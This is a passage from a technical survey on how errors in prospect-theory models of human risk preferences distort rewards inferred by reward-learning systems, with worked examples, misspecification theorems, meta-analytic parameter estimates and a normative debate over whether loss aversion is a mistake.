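The same errors can reverse a decision under risk. Suppose an assistant has learned rewards with alpha at 0.80 and now maximises expected reward on the person's behalf. It must choose between a sure reward of 52 and a gamble with an even chance of 100 or nothing. The learned reward of 52 is 77.2, and half the learned reward of 100 is 79.2, so the assistant gambles, although the gamble's true expected reward is only 50. It makes this mistake for any sure reward between 50 and 53.3, so the person loses at most 3.3 in expected reward each time. The proportional loss is larger for long shots. The assistant would give up a sure reward of 1.5 for a 1% chance of 100, which has a true expected reward of 1.

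The lambda error can do more harm. For example, an even chance of winning 100 or losing 70 has an expected reward of 15. With lambda at 1.5, the assistant estimates the loss of 70 as 111 and the expected reward as −5.5, so it turns the gamble down.

An error in w can even reverse the inferred order of sure outcomes if the learner asked about them at different probabilities. With the delta error above, the learner would estimate a loss of 1,000 as 1,722 if it asked about that loss at a probability of 1%, and a loss of 1,500 as 1,398 if it asked at 50%. The assistant would then choose a loss of 1,500 to avoid a loss of 1,000.

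Something similar happens when the reward has to be a weighted sum of features, because such a sum can't reproduce the curve of R^1.1. Suppose pain relief appears in the questions only in amounts worth 100, and alertness only in amounts worth 10. A learner with alpha at 0.80 overestimates the weight on pain relief by 26% relative to the weight on alertness. It then ranks a guaranteed 9 units of pain relief above a guaranteed 10 units of alertness, even though both features are worth the same per unit.

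### How accurately choices reveal the parameters

The size of these errors depends on which gambles people choose between. Broomell and Bhatia (2014) measured how well a set of gambles discriminates between parameter values in CPT. Sloman, Broomell and Kusuma (2020), in *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation*, found that this also depends on the parameter's true value. They simulated 300 people who each chose one gamble from each of 200 random pairs. A third had an alpha of 0.2, a third 0.5 and a third 0.8, with gamma and kappa fixed at 0.5. The estimates of alpha clustered tightly around the true value for people with an alpha of 0.8 and scattered widely for those with 0.2.

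A low alpha flattens the value function, so different prizes feel almost the same and choices provide little information. Doubling a prize of 100 adds about 30 to its felt value if alpha is 0.8, but less than 0.4 if alpha is 0.2. Sloman and colleagues gave everyone the same kappa, so their low-alpha people also chose nearly at random, which may exaggerate the effect of a low alpha. Someone with a low alpha and a high kappa would be easier to measure.

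They then picked the 200 pairs to which people with an alpha between 0.1 and 0.3 should respond most strongly. This made the estimates more precise for alphas of 0.2 and 0.5 but slightly less precise for an alpha of 0.8. When they estimated alpha and gamma together, gamma was easier to recover from people with a high alpha. So no fixed questionnaire is best for everyone, and choosing one that suits a person requires already knowing something about that person's parameters.

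Loss aversion is a harder case. Researchers often measure it with accept-reject tasks, in which people accept or refuse a series of gambles, each with an even chance of winning one amount or losing another. In *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual's Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*, Walasek and Stewart used parameter recovery to test how well this works. They made the model as simple as possible, with alpha and beta set to 1 and equal weights for gain and loss. Each simulated person judged 100 gambles with stakes from 2 to 20 dollars.

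When the true lambda was 2.25, the estimate fell below 1.99 in 30% of cases and above 2.62 in another 30%. With a linear value function, the inferred size of a loss would therefore be off by at least 13% in 60% of cases, even though the model has the right form.

Loss aversion (lambda) is hard to estimate because its effect is difficult to separate from that of a parameter many applications leave out, a general bias towards accepting or refusing gambles whatever the stakes. On a plot of gains against losses, a line separates the gambles a person accepts from those they refuse. Lambda sets the line's slope, and the bias helps set its height. The line can pivot around its middle with little change in the number of gambles on each side, so a higher lambda with a bias towards accepting fits almost as well as a lower lambda without one. The task reliably measures only the share of gambles the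 person accepts. Dropping the bias does not solve the problem, because the simpler model fitted significantly worse for 15 to 48% of the real participants, depending on the experiment.

Asking more questions improves estimates of lambda, though Walasek and Stewart conclude that it barely helps. In their simulation of a person with a lambda of 1.26, the middle half of the estimates covered a range of 0.21 after 64 questions and 0.07 after 640. Random error usually shrinks at this rate, and the second range is narrow enough for most purposes. The main obstacle is that few people will answer 640 questions about coin tosses. Walasek and Stewart also note that a group's average lambda is much easier to estimate than an individual's, which supports the hierarchical methods described earlier.

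Collecting more answers also can't correct the error that arises when lambda, the loss-aversion coefficient, changes with the questions asked. *Context-Dependent Sensitivity to Losses* (Walasek and Stewart, 2018) cites the pair's earlier finding that changing the range of gains and losses on offer can make loss aversion appear or disappear. A learner that measures lambda with one range and uses it to correct choices from another may therefore use the wrong value, however precisely it measured it.

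Choice sensitivity, kappa, also trades off against alpha. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2022), in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, warn that strong correlations between parameters make each one harder to estimate and interpret. Near a prize of 100, for example, lowering alpha from 0.88 to 0.80 while raising kappa by 59% leaves the person's response to small differences in the prize unchanged. At prizes of 10 or 1,000 the two versions' responses differ by about 20%, so data from a narrow range of stakes hardly distinguish them. Gambles help a little. An even chance of 100 or nothing is worth a sure 37 when alpha is 0.88 and a sure 34 when it is 0.80, but a gap that small is hard to detect in noisy answers. Confusing the two versions has little effect on prediction, but it does distort the inferred reward, because an alpha of 0.80 produces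 the exaggeration of large rewards described above.

### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

Prospect theory is only one way for a model of choice to be wrong, and more general results address whether an almost correct model guarantees an almost correct reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first show that it does not. They measure the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's policy and the assumed one, which is how much more probable, on a logarithmic scale, the person's actions are in reality than under the model. They measure the reward's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

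In tasks with continuous actions, a person can provably be arbitrarily close to the model in every state and still cause a large error in the inferred reward. In the theorem as stated, the squared error can exceed half the largest squared distance between any two possible parameter values. That constant is slightly too large, since an estimate in the middle of an interval is off by at most half the interval's length, which gives a squared error of at most a quarter of the squared length. The general conclusion still holds. The error can be unbounded only if the set of possible rewards is unbounded.

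The proof constructs a person who follows the model except for a strong attraction to tiny intervals around exactly the actions in the data. In one example, actions range from 0 to 1, and the learner sees a single action at 1. It infers that the person likes high numbers, but the person actually likes low numbers and vastly overvalues actions in a tiny interval around 1. Hong and colleagues reasonably consider such a person unlikely, because the bias has to coincide with the data.

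Probability weighting can produce a similar gap without such a coincidence. Suppose a person faces a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing 1,000 and is close to indifferent about taking it, with kappa at 0.1. If the learner uses a delta of 0.80 instead of the person's actual 0.69, its predicted probability of taking the risk is off by only 0.6 percentage points, and an analyst would need about 25,000 choices to notice. Yet with enough such data, the learner would infer a loss 4.2 times the true one.

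Hong and colleagues' positive result needs two assumptions. The true parameters must be identifiable, and the true and assumed policies must both be strongly log-concave. The second condition means that, as the reward parameters change, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards at least as fast as a parabola with curvature c. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × (average divergence in the states the person visits).

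For example, if c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most 0.2. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error. In the 1 in 100,000 example, the choices hardly depend on the size of the loss, so c is tiny and the bound allows a huge error.

#### Does CPT meet the condition?

As stated, the condition is too strict even for an expected-utility learner with several weights. A single comparison carries no information about some combinations of the weights, so its log-probability is flat in those directions. The proof still works if the average log-probability over all questions curves enough, which varied questions can achieve. The expected-utility learner's log-likelihood at least never curves upwards.

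The theorem requires a log-likelihood that is concave in the reward, but CPT's can be convex in places. Suppose a person with the 1992 median parameters and a kappa of 0.01 chooses an even chance of losing R over a sure loss of 100. The log-probability of that choice is about −3.2 if R is 1,000, −6.9 if R is 2,000 and −10.4 if R is 3,000. It falls by 3.7 and then by only 3.5, because v flattens as losses grow. The log-likelihood can also have kinks where an unknown reward crosses the reference point or where outcomes change rank. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for CPT in its usual form.

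Given which outcomes are gains and how they rank, the learner can treat R^beta as the unknown instead of R. V is then a weighted sum of unknowns, which makes the log-likelihood concave. For errors in w or lambda, varied questions over a limited range of rewards would then bound the error in R^beta, and this converts into a bound on the error in R. This doesn't work for an error in alpha or beta, because the unknown would then be defined differently for the person and the learner.

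Log-concavity can also fail without prospect theory. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is the best action when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Log-concavity excludes actions that become less attractive as a reward rises and then more attractive again.

#### What their tests cover

In experiments, Hong and colleagues found that better models of the person led to more accurate inferred rewards. Three grid worlds contained a distant goal with an unknown reward, a nearer stopping point worth 1, and lava. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated that risk, and others were short-sighted. In the game Lunar Lander, the researchers inferred the position of the landing pad from simulated players who misjudged the effect of their engines or had not finished learning. They also trained a policy to imitate ten human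 players, who tended to crash because they did not allow properly for gravity. As the researchers moved the assumed model step by step from a near-optimal player towards this policy, the error in the inferred reward fell.

None of these tests simulates prospect theory. The test with people who underestimated the chance of going astray comes closest, but a 30% chance is not a rare event, and the table above suggests that errors in w matter least at about that probability. Each test also had a single unknown number with a limited range, so the learner could not trade one reward off against another. The test with human players improves the model by blending in the correct answer, which reduces all its errors at once. An analyst who gets lambda right but leaves delta wrong corrects only one error, and the combined error could grow if the two had been cancelling each other.

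The theory also promises far less than the experiments delivered. For a person who has the wrong transition probabilities in mind, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in the probabilities) / (1 − d)².

In the grid environments, with five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the bound is 75,000 times the error in the probabilities. An error of 0.01 would give a bound of 750, which is too large to be useful. The small errors observed in these grids are therefore evidence about those environments, and it is unclear how far that evidence applies to rare events with large losses.

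### Which errors leave the reward usable

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask exactly which errors a learner can tolerate if it sees unlimited data. They count an error as tolerable if the learned reward has the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

A learner that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error. One that assumes Boltzmann rationality meets the looser standard as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. It meets the stricter standard only if its only error is in kappa. None of the usual models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities under either standard.

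A person who follows CPT can fail even the looser test, as Anna does by usually refusing a gamble with a positive expected reward.

By the same reasoning, a CPT learner's error in kappa is acceptable if alpha equals beta and nothing else is wrong, because it multiplies every reward by the same factor and so doesn't change any decision. An error in v or w can change the ranking of risky options, so neither is acceptable by the strict standard.

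That standard treats a tiny error like a large one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces it with a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only if both rank all policies alike. Even by this measure, for any continuous model of behaviour, including Boltzmann rationality, two almost identical policies can come from very different rewards. One reason is that someone with very weak preferences chooses almost at random, as does someone with equally weak preferences in the opposite direction. Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small mistake in the discount factor or transition probabilities can lead to a distance of at least 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards, at which the two are almost unrelated.

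The result about probabilities, and so the danger of misestimating w, depends on which rewards the learner may choose. Suppose a route ends in a collision 1% of the time. Adding a bonus M to every safe arrival and a penalty of 99M to every collision leaves the expected reward unchanged, so behaviour places no limit on M. If the true risk is 1.1%, the same additions lower the route's expected reward by 0.1M, or 100 when M is 1,000. A learner using the incorrect 1% figure could choose such a reward and still fit the observed choices perfectly.

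A sensible learner would have no reason to pick it. A learner that learns a few feature weights, or prefers small rewards to large ones, rules out most values of M. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is among those left. The assumptions that help separate reward from distortion can therefore also limit the damage from small errors.

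Skalse and Abate object to three things in Hong and colleagues' analysis: its measure of distance, its assumption that one reward fits best, and its reliance on log-concavity, which they consider opaque and largely unexamined. The first objection is right. Doubling every reward changes no decision under expected utility, but the measure counts it as a large error, while it counts two tiny rewards with opposite signs as close. But Skalse and Abate's theorems describe the worst reward a learner could choose and give little information about the one it usually would choose. The errors worked out above for CPT are systematic and can be several times the true value for rare losses, but they grow smoothly with the error in the parameter.

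A learner can also be wrong about which options the person considered, which is separate from any error in v or w. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies this kind of mistake. If a shopper buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because it was the only one they noticed, the learner may infer that they like paying more for flashy packaging. In simulations, the typical mistake of this kind did no harm, but in the worst cases the learner inferred the opposite of the true reward. Similarly, a learner that estimates lambda from refusals will attribute a refusal to loss aversion even if the person never noticed the option.

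### Limiting the damage

A Bayesian learner with a joint posterior over rewards and distortion parameters can average the reward over that posterior instead of assuming that one set of parameters is correct. Suppose a person's choices between gains and losses fit a loss of 1,000 if lambda is 2.25, 1,585 if it is 1.5 and 721 if it is 3, and the three values are equally plausible. The average loss is 1,102, which a planner should use if it maximises expected reward. Plugging in the average lambda would give 1,000. The rewards need a common unit, such as a minute of delay, before the learner averages them, or the posterior samples with the largest scale will dominate. Averaging also can't correct an error that every plausible parameter value shares, such as the wrong formula for w.

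Asking about well-chosen probabilities can reduce the error. The delta error in the table almost disappears at 30%, where the curves for 0.69 and 0.80 nearly meet. Under Prelec's one-parameter formula, all the curves cross at about 37%, so the learner would infer the right loss from a question at that probability, whatever it assumes about gamma or delta. Asking people to imagine a one in three chance of a collision may therefore give a better estimate of the loss they assign to it than asking about a realistic risk, if they can take the question seriously. A learner that only watches people drive can't ask such questions.

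Questions that are good for measuring a reward tell us little about w, because w makes no difference to the answers. To learn about w, a computer can choose each question based on earlier answers. *Discriminating among probability weighting functions using adaptive design optimization* describes simulations and choice experiments that use this approach to find questions for which rival weighting functions predict different choices. Sloman and colleagues suggest that adaptive methods could also avoid the trade-off they found between measuring low and high values of alpha. Walasek and Stewart object that lambdas can't be compared between people who answer different questions, because the questions influence the estimates. This matters more for research on differences between people than for learning one person's reward.

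A planner can also check whether its uncertainty about lambda affects the decision. With the three values of lambda above, avoiding a 1% risk of the loss is worth between 7.2 and 15.9. The planner should therefore take a detour that costs 5 and reject one that costs 20. It needs a better estimate of lambda only if the detour costs between 7.2 and 15.9, in which case it could ask another question or leave the decision to the person. Skalse and Abate also recommend examining learned rewards carefully, combining them with other sources of data, and using planning methods that allow for errors in the reward.

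The most cautious of these methods plan for the worst plausible case, here a loss of 1,585. If lambda is actually 2.25, the planner overestimates losses by 59%, which restores part of the loss aversion that the correction was supposed to remove.

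## How well prospect theory describes the people whose rewards are inferred

In the examples above, the person followed cumulative prospect theory exactly and only the learner's parameters were wrong, but real people follow the theory approximately at best. Whether correcting for distortions helps them depends on how large their distortions are, how much people differ, and whether they distort everyday risks the same way they distort gambles in a questionnaire.

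### The 1979 questions in 19 countries

Researchers have since put 17 of Kahneman and Tversky's questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts. With the countries pooled, 15 of the 16 questions that had produced a clear majority in 1979 again produced a majority for the same answer. The majorities were usually smaller, and 77% of the effects measured in individual countries were weaker than the originals.

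The case against expected utility rests on pairs of questions, and 12 of 13 pairs showed the original pattern. Prospect theory could account for 91% of people's answers to these pairs, but answers chosen by coin toss would fit it 75% of the time, because two of the four ways to answer a pair usually fit both theories, one fits only prospect theory and one fits neither. A more informative result is that 47% of the answers departed from expected utility in the direction prospect theory predicts, and only 9% in the opposite direction.

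For a typical person, then, a correction probably moves the inferred reward in the right direction. The replication did not estimate parameters, so it can't show how far the correction should go. Not everyone showed every pattern, either. Out of 13 pairs, the most common number on which a person's answers fit only prospect theory was five.

The weakest result was the switch from avoiding risk over gains to seeking it over losses, which the theory attributes partly to the curvature of v for losses. A person with the 1992 probability weights but a straight v for losses would accept a sure loss of up to 39.7 to avoid a 1% risk of losing 1,000. An analyst who corrects this answer using all the 1992 medians would infer that the possible loss is about 1,550 rather than 1,000.

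### Average parameters and their spread

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates of lambda from 150 articles. The mean was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. The 1992 value of 2.25 is therefore somewhat high.

That narrow interval describes the mean, and a particular group of people can be far from that mean. The working paper by Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, puts the standard deviation of lambda between papers at about 0.74. With the skewed distribution they fitted, the middle 95% of papers would have a lambda between about 0.9 and 3.8. Differences in study design explained only 14.4% of the variance between estimates, so an analyst can't choose a much better value by looking up studies that resemble the task at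 hand.

In 85 cases where researchers reported both the mean and the median of their participants' lambdas, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, because a few people had very high values. An analyst who wants to describe a typical person should use the median.

Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, did the same for the other parameters, using 812 estimates from 166 papers with about 52,000 participants. Their averages correspond to an exponent of 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, so v bends considerably more than with the 1992 value of 0.88. For probability weighting, the average sensitivity was 0.68, where 1 means no distortion, and the average height of the curve was 0.98. These two can serve as r and s in the two-parameter weighting function that Stott fitted.

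The new averages change the collision example a great deal. Suppose a person has these weights, an exponent of 0.70 for both gains and losses, and a lambda of 1.955. They face a 1% risk of a collision, which would be a loss of 1,000. The table shows what two learners infer from the person's answers.

| Question | Person's answer | Cost inferred assuming expected utility | Cost inferred with the 1992 medians |
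|---|---|---|---|
| Sure loss they would accept to avoid the risk | 10.5 | 1,054 | 412 |
| Payment they would need to take the risk | 29.2 | 2,894 | 410 |

The expected-utility learner's estimate is almost right for the first question, because the curvature of v nearly cancels the extra weight on the 1% risk. Correcting it with the 1992 medians makes it much less accurate. On the second question, where loss aversion matters, the two learners' estimates are about equally wrong in opposite directions. The two corrected estimates are nearly identical, but both are less than half the true cost.

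The person in this example is an average, and perhaps no real person has all these values. Imai and colleagues found large differences between studies here too. They estimated a 99.2% probability that a new study would find the usual insensitivity to probabilities, but the study characteristics they recorded explained only 21.5% of the variance in its strength. So the direction of the distortion is much better established than its size.

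### People who do not distort probabilities

In *Risk and Rationality* (2010), Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper looked for distinct types of people in two Swiss experiments and one Chinese experiment with real gains and losses. They used a finite mixture model, which assumes that each person belongs to one of a few types, each with its own parameters. They estimated the parameters and size of each type, then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each person belonged to it.

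In all three data sets, roughly 80% of people distorted probabilities, to varying degrees, and the other 20% behaved almost as if they maximised expected value. The model assigned nearly every person to one of the two types with a probability close to 1. These clear assignments make it practical to treat the types differently, and Bruhin and colleagues recommend using a mix of theories. But the assignments don't prove that people fall into exactly two groups, because the model assumes a small number of types from the start.

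Correcting everyone's answers in the same way would harm the fifth of people who don't distort probabilities or losses. For example, the adviser corrected the chronic pain patient's utility from 0.90 to 0.65 and then recommended an operation with an 80% chance of success. If the patient is in that fifth, 0.90 was the right figure, and the operation lowers their expected utility by 0.10.

If the patient has the 1992 parameters, the operation raises it by 0.15. An adviser who can't tell which type the patient is should therefore recommend the operation unless the probability that the patient's answer is undistorted exceeds 60%. With Bruhin and colleagues' proportions, that probability would be about 20%, if people choose about their health as they do about money.

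Loss aversion may be less common than the averages suggest. In three surveys of representative samples of the US population, with real payments and 3,000 people across the three, about half were loss tolerant, meaning they accepted gambles with a possible loss even though the average result was negative. Experts had predicted that 70 to 90% would be loss averse. Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, so experiments with university students may exaggerate it.

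Brown and colleagues found the opposite tendency across studies, with higher lambdas in samples of the general population than in samples of students. Walasek and Stewart found that a general bias towards accepting gambles can look like a low lambda, so differences in how researchers measure lambda may explain part of the conflict.

For reward learning, the conflict matters most for people with a low lambda. If someone's lambda is 0.8 and the analyst corrects with 1.955, the analyst will infer losses at about 36% of their true size, assuming a beta of 0.88. Without that correction, the figure would be 78%.

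### Which reference point people use

Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020), in *Searching for the Reference Point*, estimated the reference point r0 from choices instead of assuming it. In their experiment, 139 students and employees of a technical university in Moldova each made 70 choices between gambles. One in three participants played one of their chosen gambles for real and won, on average, more than half a week's salary.

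The researchers compared six rules for setting the reference point. A choice between two gambles illustrates how the rules differ. One gamble pays 100 or nothing with equal probability, and the other pays 75 with a probability of 25% and otherwise pays 25.

| Rule | Reference point in this choice | Estimated share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 30% |
| MaxMin: the most one can be sure of getting | 25 | 30% |
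| The gamble itself | each possible payoff of the gamble, with its probability | 20% |
| MinMax: the smaller of the two top prizes | 75 | 10% |
| The gamble's expected value | 50 for the first gamble, 37.5 for the second | 6% |
| The most probable payoff | 25 | 1% |

Median fitted loss aversion (lambda) varied with the rule people used to set their reference point, from 0.50 in the MinMax group to 2.44 in the expected-value group. Every payoff was positive, so people whose reference point was the status quo never faced a loss. Their choices therefore contain no information about lambda, and their estimates must come from the statistical model's assumptions and the other participants' choices.

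The shares also depend on the rest of the model. When the researchers removed probability weighting from the models in which each gamble has its own reference point, the share for "the gamble itself" fell from 20% to 10%, and the share for MaxMin rose to 44%. The status quo and MaxMin together described most people in every version the researchers tried.

A learner that assumes the wrong rule for the reference point will misjudge the reward even if it knows every other parameter. Suppose a person with the 1992 median parameters chooses between a sure sum and an even chance of 100 or nothing. If their reference point is the status quo, they value the gamble the same as a sure 37. If they use MaxMin, the sure sum becomes the reference point, the possible zero counts as a loss, and they value the gamble the same as a sure 27. A learner that assumes the status quo when the person uses MaxMin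 infers that the prize is worth about 71 instead of 100. A learner that makes the opposite mistake infers about 140.

For the patient with chronic pain, however, the two most common rules give the same reference point, because life with the pain is both the status quo and the outcome the patient can be sure of. The reference point in Bleichrodt and colleagues' correction is therefore better supported for this patient than for someone choosing between sums of money.

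The results offer less support for Ratliff and Mazumdar's model, in which people judge each outcome against what they expected. Baillon and colleagues found little use of expectations as reference points, but their participants made each choice without having learned from earlier outcomes. Someone who makes the same journey every day has more chance to form an expectation.

### Odds learned from experience

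In nearly all the studies so far, the researchers told people the probabilities. But a driver, a shopper or a patient with a recurring illness often has to learn them from experience. Imai and colleagues exclude choices based on experience from their meta-analysis, but note that many studies of these choices have found the opposite distortion, an S-shaped weighting curve that gives rare events too little weight.

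If someone has learned the odds from experience, correcting their choices as if the odds had been described can therefore make the error larger. Suppose a driver gives a 1% risk of collision a weight of only 0.5%, and the other parameters are the 1992 medians. To avoid a collision that costs 1,000, the driver would accept a sure loss of at most 2.4. The expected-utility learner would infer from this that a collision costs 243, which is already too low, and a learner that corrects for overweighting would lower the estimate further, to 95.

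Experience can also mislead people about the odds. A driver who faces a 1% risk of collision 50 times has a 61% chance of never having one. If the driver concludes that there is no risk, they will accept no delay to avoid it, and a learner that assumes they know the true odds will infer that they do not mind colliding. The right weighting function would not fix this error, because the driver is wrong about the odds. Correcting it would require knowing what the driver had seen, or asking them.

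People often have both kinds of information, as when a driver knows the accident statistics for a road and has years of experience on it. Imai and colleagues describe an experiment by Oprea and Vieider in which people received full descriptions of the gambles and saw samples of their outcomes. The samples added no new information, yet the usual insensitivity to probabilities disappeared. An analyst who corrected these people's answers for overweighting rare events would underestimate how much such events mattered to them.

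This is a serious problem for inverse reinforcement learning because its demonstrations usually come from people who learned the risks by experience, whereas the standard CPT parameters come from people who read about them.

### When the question changes the distortion

Among the study characteristics that Imai and colleagues examined, the way researchers asked people about gambles best predicted the fitted parameters. The value curve was straighter when people worked through a list of choices than when they made separate choices between two options. Asking people directly how much they would pay or accept for a gamble was associated with lower probability weights. Prospect theory does not predict such differences. Imai and colleagues caution that other features of the studies may be responsible, since most researchers did not vary the method while keeping everything else the same.

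People were more sensitive to probabilities when the probabilities varied from one choice to the next than when the sure amount varied, and some studies that varied the probabilities even found too much sensitivity. The 1992 medians come from choices with varying sure amounts, so they may overcorrect answers to the standard gamble, which varies the probabilities. This could help explain why the standard-gamble answers in Oliver's study became less consistent when he corrected them for probability weighting.

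How a person values a gamble can also depend on the other options offered. Researchers have found that models in which people treat a gamble differently depending on its context predict a large set of risky choices better than prospect theory does. If people choose this way, no single inverse transformation works for every question. A learner that measures v and w in one context and inverts them in another will mistake the effect of the new context for a difference in reward.

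Better predictions don't guarantee a more accurate estimate of the reward, though, as Shah and colleagues' experiment showed. To recover a reward from a context-dependent model, the analyst still has to specify which part of the model represents the reward.

### Whether an imperfect correction is better than none

Some people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people want, expect that no descriptive theory of human preferences will be good enough for learning values. They would assume only that a person can answer questions, but may answer the same question differently the next time. Any theory of systematic mistakes will misdescribe some people, and a system that relies on it may confidently override their real preferences.

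Others reply that this gives a system too little information. If people can be inconsistent in any way, almost any change conflicts with some preference they have expressed, and the system has no basis for deciding which preferences to respect. On this view, learning values requires a better theory than prospect theory, one that also explains which departures from consistency are mistakes.

In practice, an analyst who declines to correct for prospect theory usually ends up assuming expected utility, which describes most people's choices between stated risks less well. The useful comparison is between the error that remains after correction and the error without it. For loss aversion this is easy to calculate. If alpha equals beta and everything else is right, inferred losses are off by the factor given earlier, (lambda/lambda')^(1/beta), and ignoring loss aversion means using a lambda' of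 1. Correcting with a lambda' above 1 brings the factor proportionally closer to 1 if

lambda > √lambda'.

Correcting with the average of 1.955 therefore helps anyone whose lambda is above 1.40. Under the distribution that Brown and colleagues fitted, about 77% of the groups studied would meet this condition. A more cautious lambda' of 1.5 helps whenever lambda is above 1.22, which is true of about 86% of the groups, but it removes less of the error for people who are strongly loss averse.

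These figures describe groups, and individuals vary more. If half the population is loss tolerant, as the US surveys suggest, any lambda' above 1 will make the losses inferred for that half less accurate.

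## Whether the distortion is an error or part of what the person values

A correction for loss aversion is accurate if it recovers how bad a loss is for the person before loss aversion adds to it. That is the right target only if the extra weight on losses is a mistake. If the person cares about losses as such, even an accurate correction removes something that an assistant acting for them should keep. More choice data can't show whether the extra weight is a mistake, because choices don't separate the reward from the loss aversion in the value function v.

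Suppose Anna follows the 1992 medians and her reward equals the money she wins or loses. She refuses a bet with an even chance of winning 100 or losing 50. Should an assistant that manages her money accept the bet for her?

### Expected utility as the standard

Decision analysts would accept, because the gamble has an expected reward of 25. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, points out that Kahneman and Tversky, the founders of prospect theory, also saw the departures from expected utility as errors. They wrote in 1979 that these departures must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". They expected people to correct such choices when they noticed an inconsistency, but thought people often have no opportunity to notice. The correction that Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed for health decisions substitutes for that opportunity.

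The usual argument for expected utility is that only one branch of a gamble ever happens, so the other branches should not affect how good that one is. Probability weighting violates this principle, as in Kahneman and Tversky's problems with 3,000 and 4,000. Suppose someone who shares the preferences of most of their subjects has a 25% chance of getting to choose between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. Judging by the overall probabilities, 25% for the 3,000 and 20% for the 4,000, they plan to try for the 4,000. If they do get to choose, they want the sure 3,000 instead, although they have learned nothing new about either option.

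Loss aversion is harder to fault for inconsistency. Expected utility theory allows a loss to be arbitrarily bad. For Ben, losing 50 really is worse than winning 100 is good, so he is consistent in refusing the same gamble as Anna. To call Anna's refusal an error, the analyst must also assume that only the money should count.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. But they list loss aversion and the misestimation of probabilities among people's systematic deviations from optimality. So someone can reject expected utility as a requirement of rationality and still regard some departures from it as errors.

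### Losses that really hurt

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, give a person two sources of utility. The first is m(c), the ordinary utility of an outcome c. The second is a feeling of gain or loss, which comes from comparing m(c) with the utility of what the person recently expected. In a simple version,

total utility = m(c) + eta × (gain in m) if the outcome beats the expectation

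total utility = m(c) − eta × L × (loss in m) if it falls short,

where eta is the importance of these feelings and L is how much more strongly a loss feels than an equal gain. The model has no probability weighting.

If Anna expected no gamble, a loss affects her choices (1 + eta × L) / (1 + eta) times as much as an equal gain. With eta at 1, an L of 3.5 gives the familiar ratio of 2.25. Winning 100 is then worth 200 to her, half of it from the pleasure of winning, and losing 50 is worth −50 − 175 = −225. The average is −12.5, so the assistant should refuse the gamble.

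The advice also depends on what she expects. If she has been planning to gamble, she compares each result with both of the results she thought possible. Going ahead gives her −68.75 in total, while backing out gives her −150 because it feels like giving up a possible 100. She would therefore stick to a plan to gamble. She would also stick to a plan to refuse, which is the better plan because it gives her 0.

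An assistant that accepts this view can still take risks for her. Suppose it takes 100 independent gambles like this one and reports only the total. The chance of an overall loss is below 0.1%, and the average total is 2,500. Even if she comes to expect about 2,500 and a lower total disappoints her, taking all 100 gambles is much better for her than refusing them all.

### No preference underneath

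Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, doubt that there is an undistorted preference to recover. In their view, economists who correct choices assume that each person has an inner rational agent, whose consistent preferences are distorted before they reach the person's choices. They find no psychological evidence for such an agent. Better information and reasoning would remove some errors, but not necessarily the effect of framing. For example, someone who wants cake more when it is at the front of the counter isn't making a mistake in logic.

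Anna's gamble raises the same problem. Suppose she regards the 50 she could lose as already spent. Refusing then means getting 50 back, and accepting means an even chance of 150 or nothing. The final amounts are the same as before, but under the 1992 medians refusing has a value of 31.3 and accepting 34.6, so she accepts. If Infante and colleagues are right, there may be no fact about which choice shows what she really wants.

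Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, show how to give advice without assuming such a fact. They rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the frame. With the possible win at 100, Anna accepts in both frames if the possible loss is below about 36 and refuses in both if it is above about 60. Between those amounts, neither option ranks above the other.

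This rule is cautious, but each added frame can make it less informative. If Anna measures outcomes against the best possible result, refusing counts as a sure loss of 100, and she would accept a possible loss of up to 145 to avoid it. The rule then doesn't rank accepting against refusing when the possible loss is between 36 and 145. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude choices in which the person misunderstood the options, but then the analyst must again decide what counts as an error.

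The table gives the advice that follows for the original gamble.

| View | What counts | Value of accepting compared with refusing | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Money | +25 | Accept |
| Kőszegi and Rabin | Money and feelings of gain and loss | −12.5 | Refuse |
| Infante and colleagues | No preference independent of the frame | No single figure | Leave the choice to Anna |
| Bernheim and Rangel | Choices that agree across frames | No ranking | Either is defensible |

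### Accepting one distortion and rejecting another

An assistant can treat some parts of prospect theory as errors and others as part of what the person values. Anna might want it to respect her dislike of losses but not her overweighting of small risks. She refuses the even-chance gamble mainly because of loss aversion, so if the assistant corrected only her probability weighting, its advice would not change.

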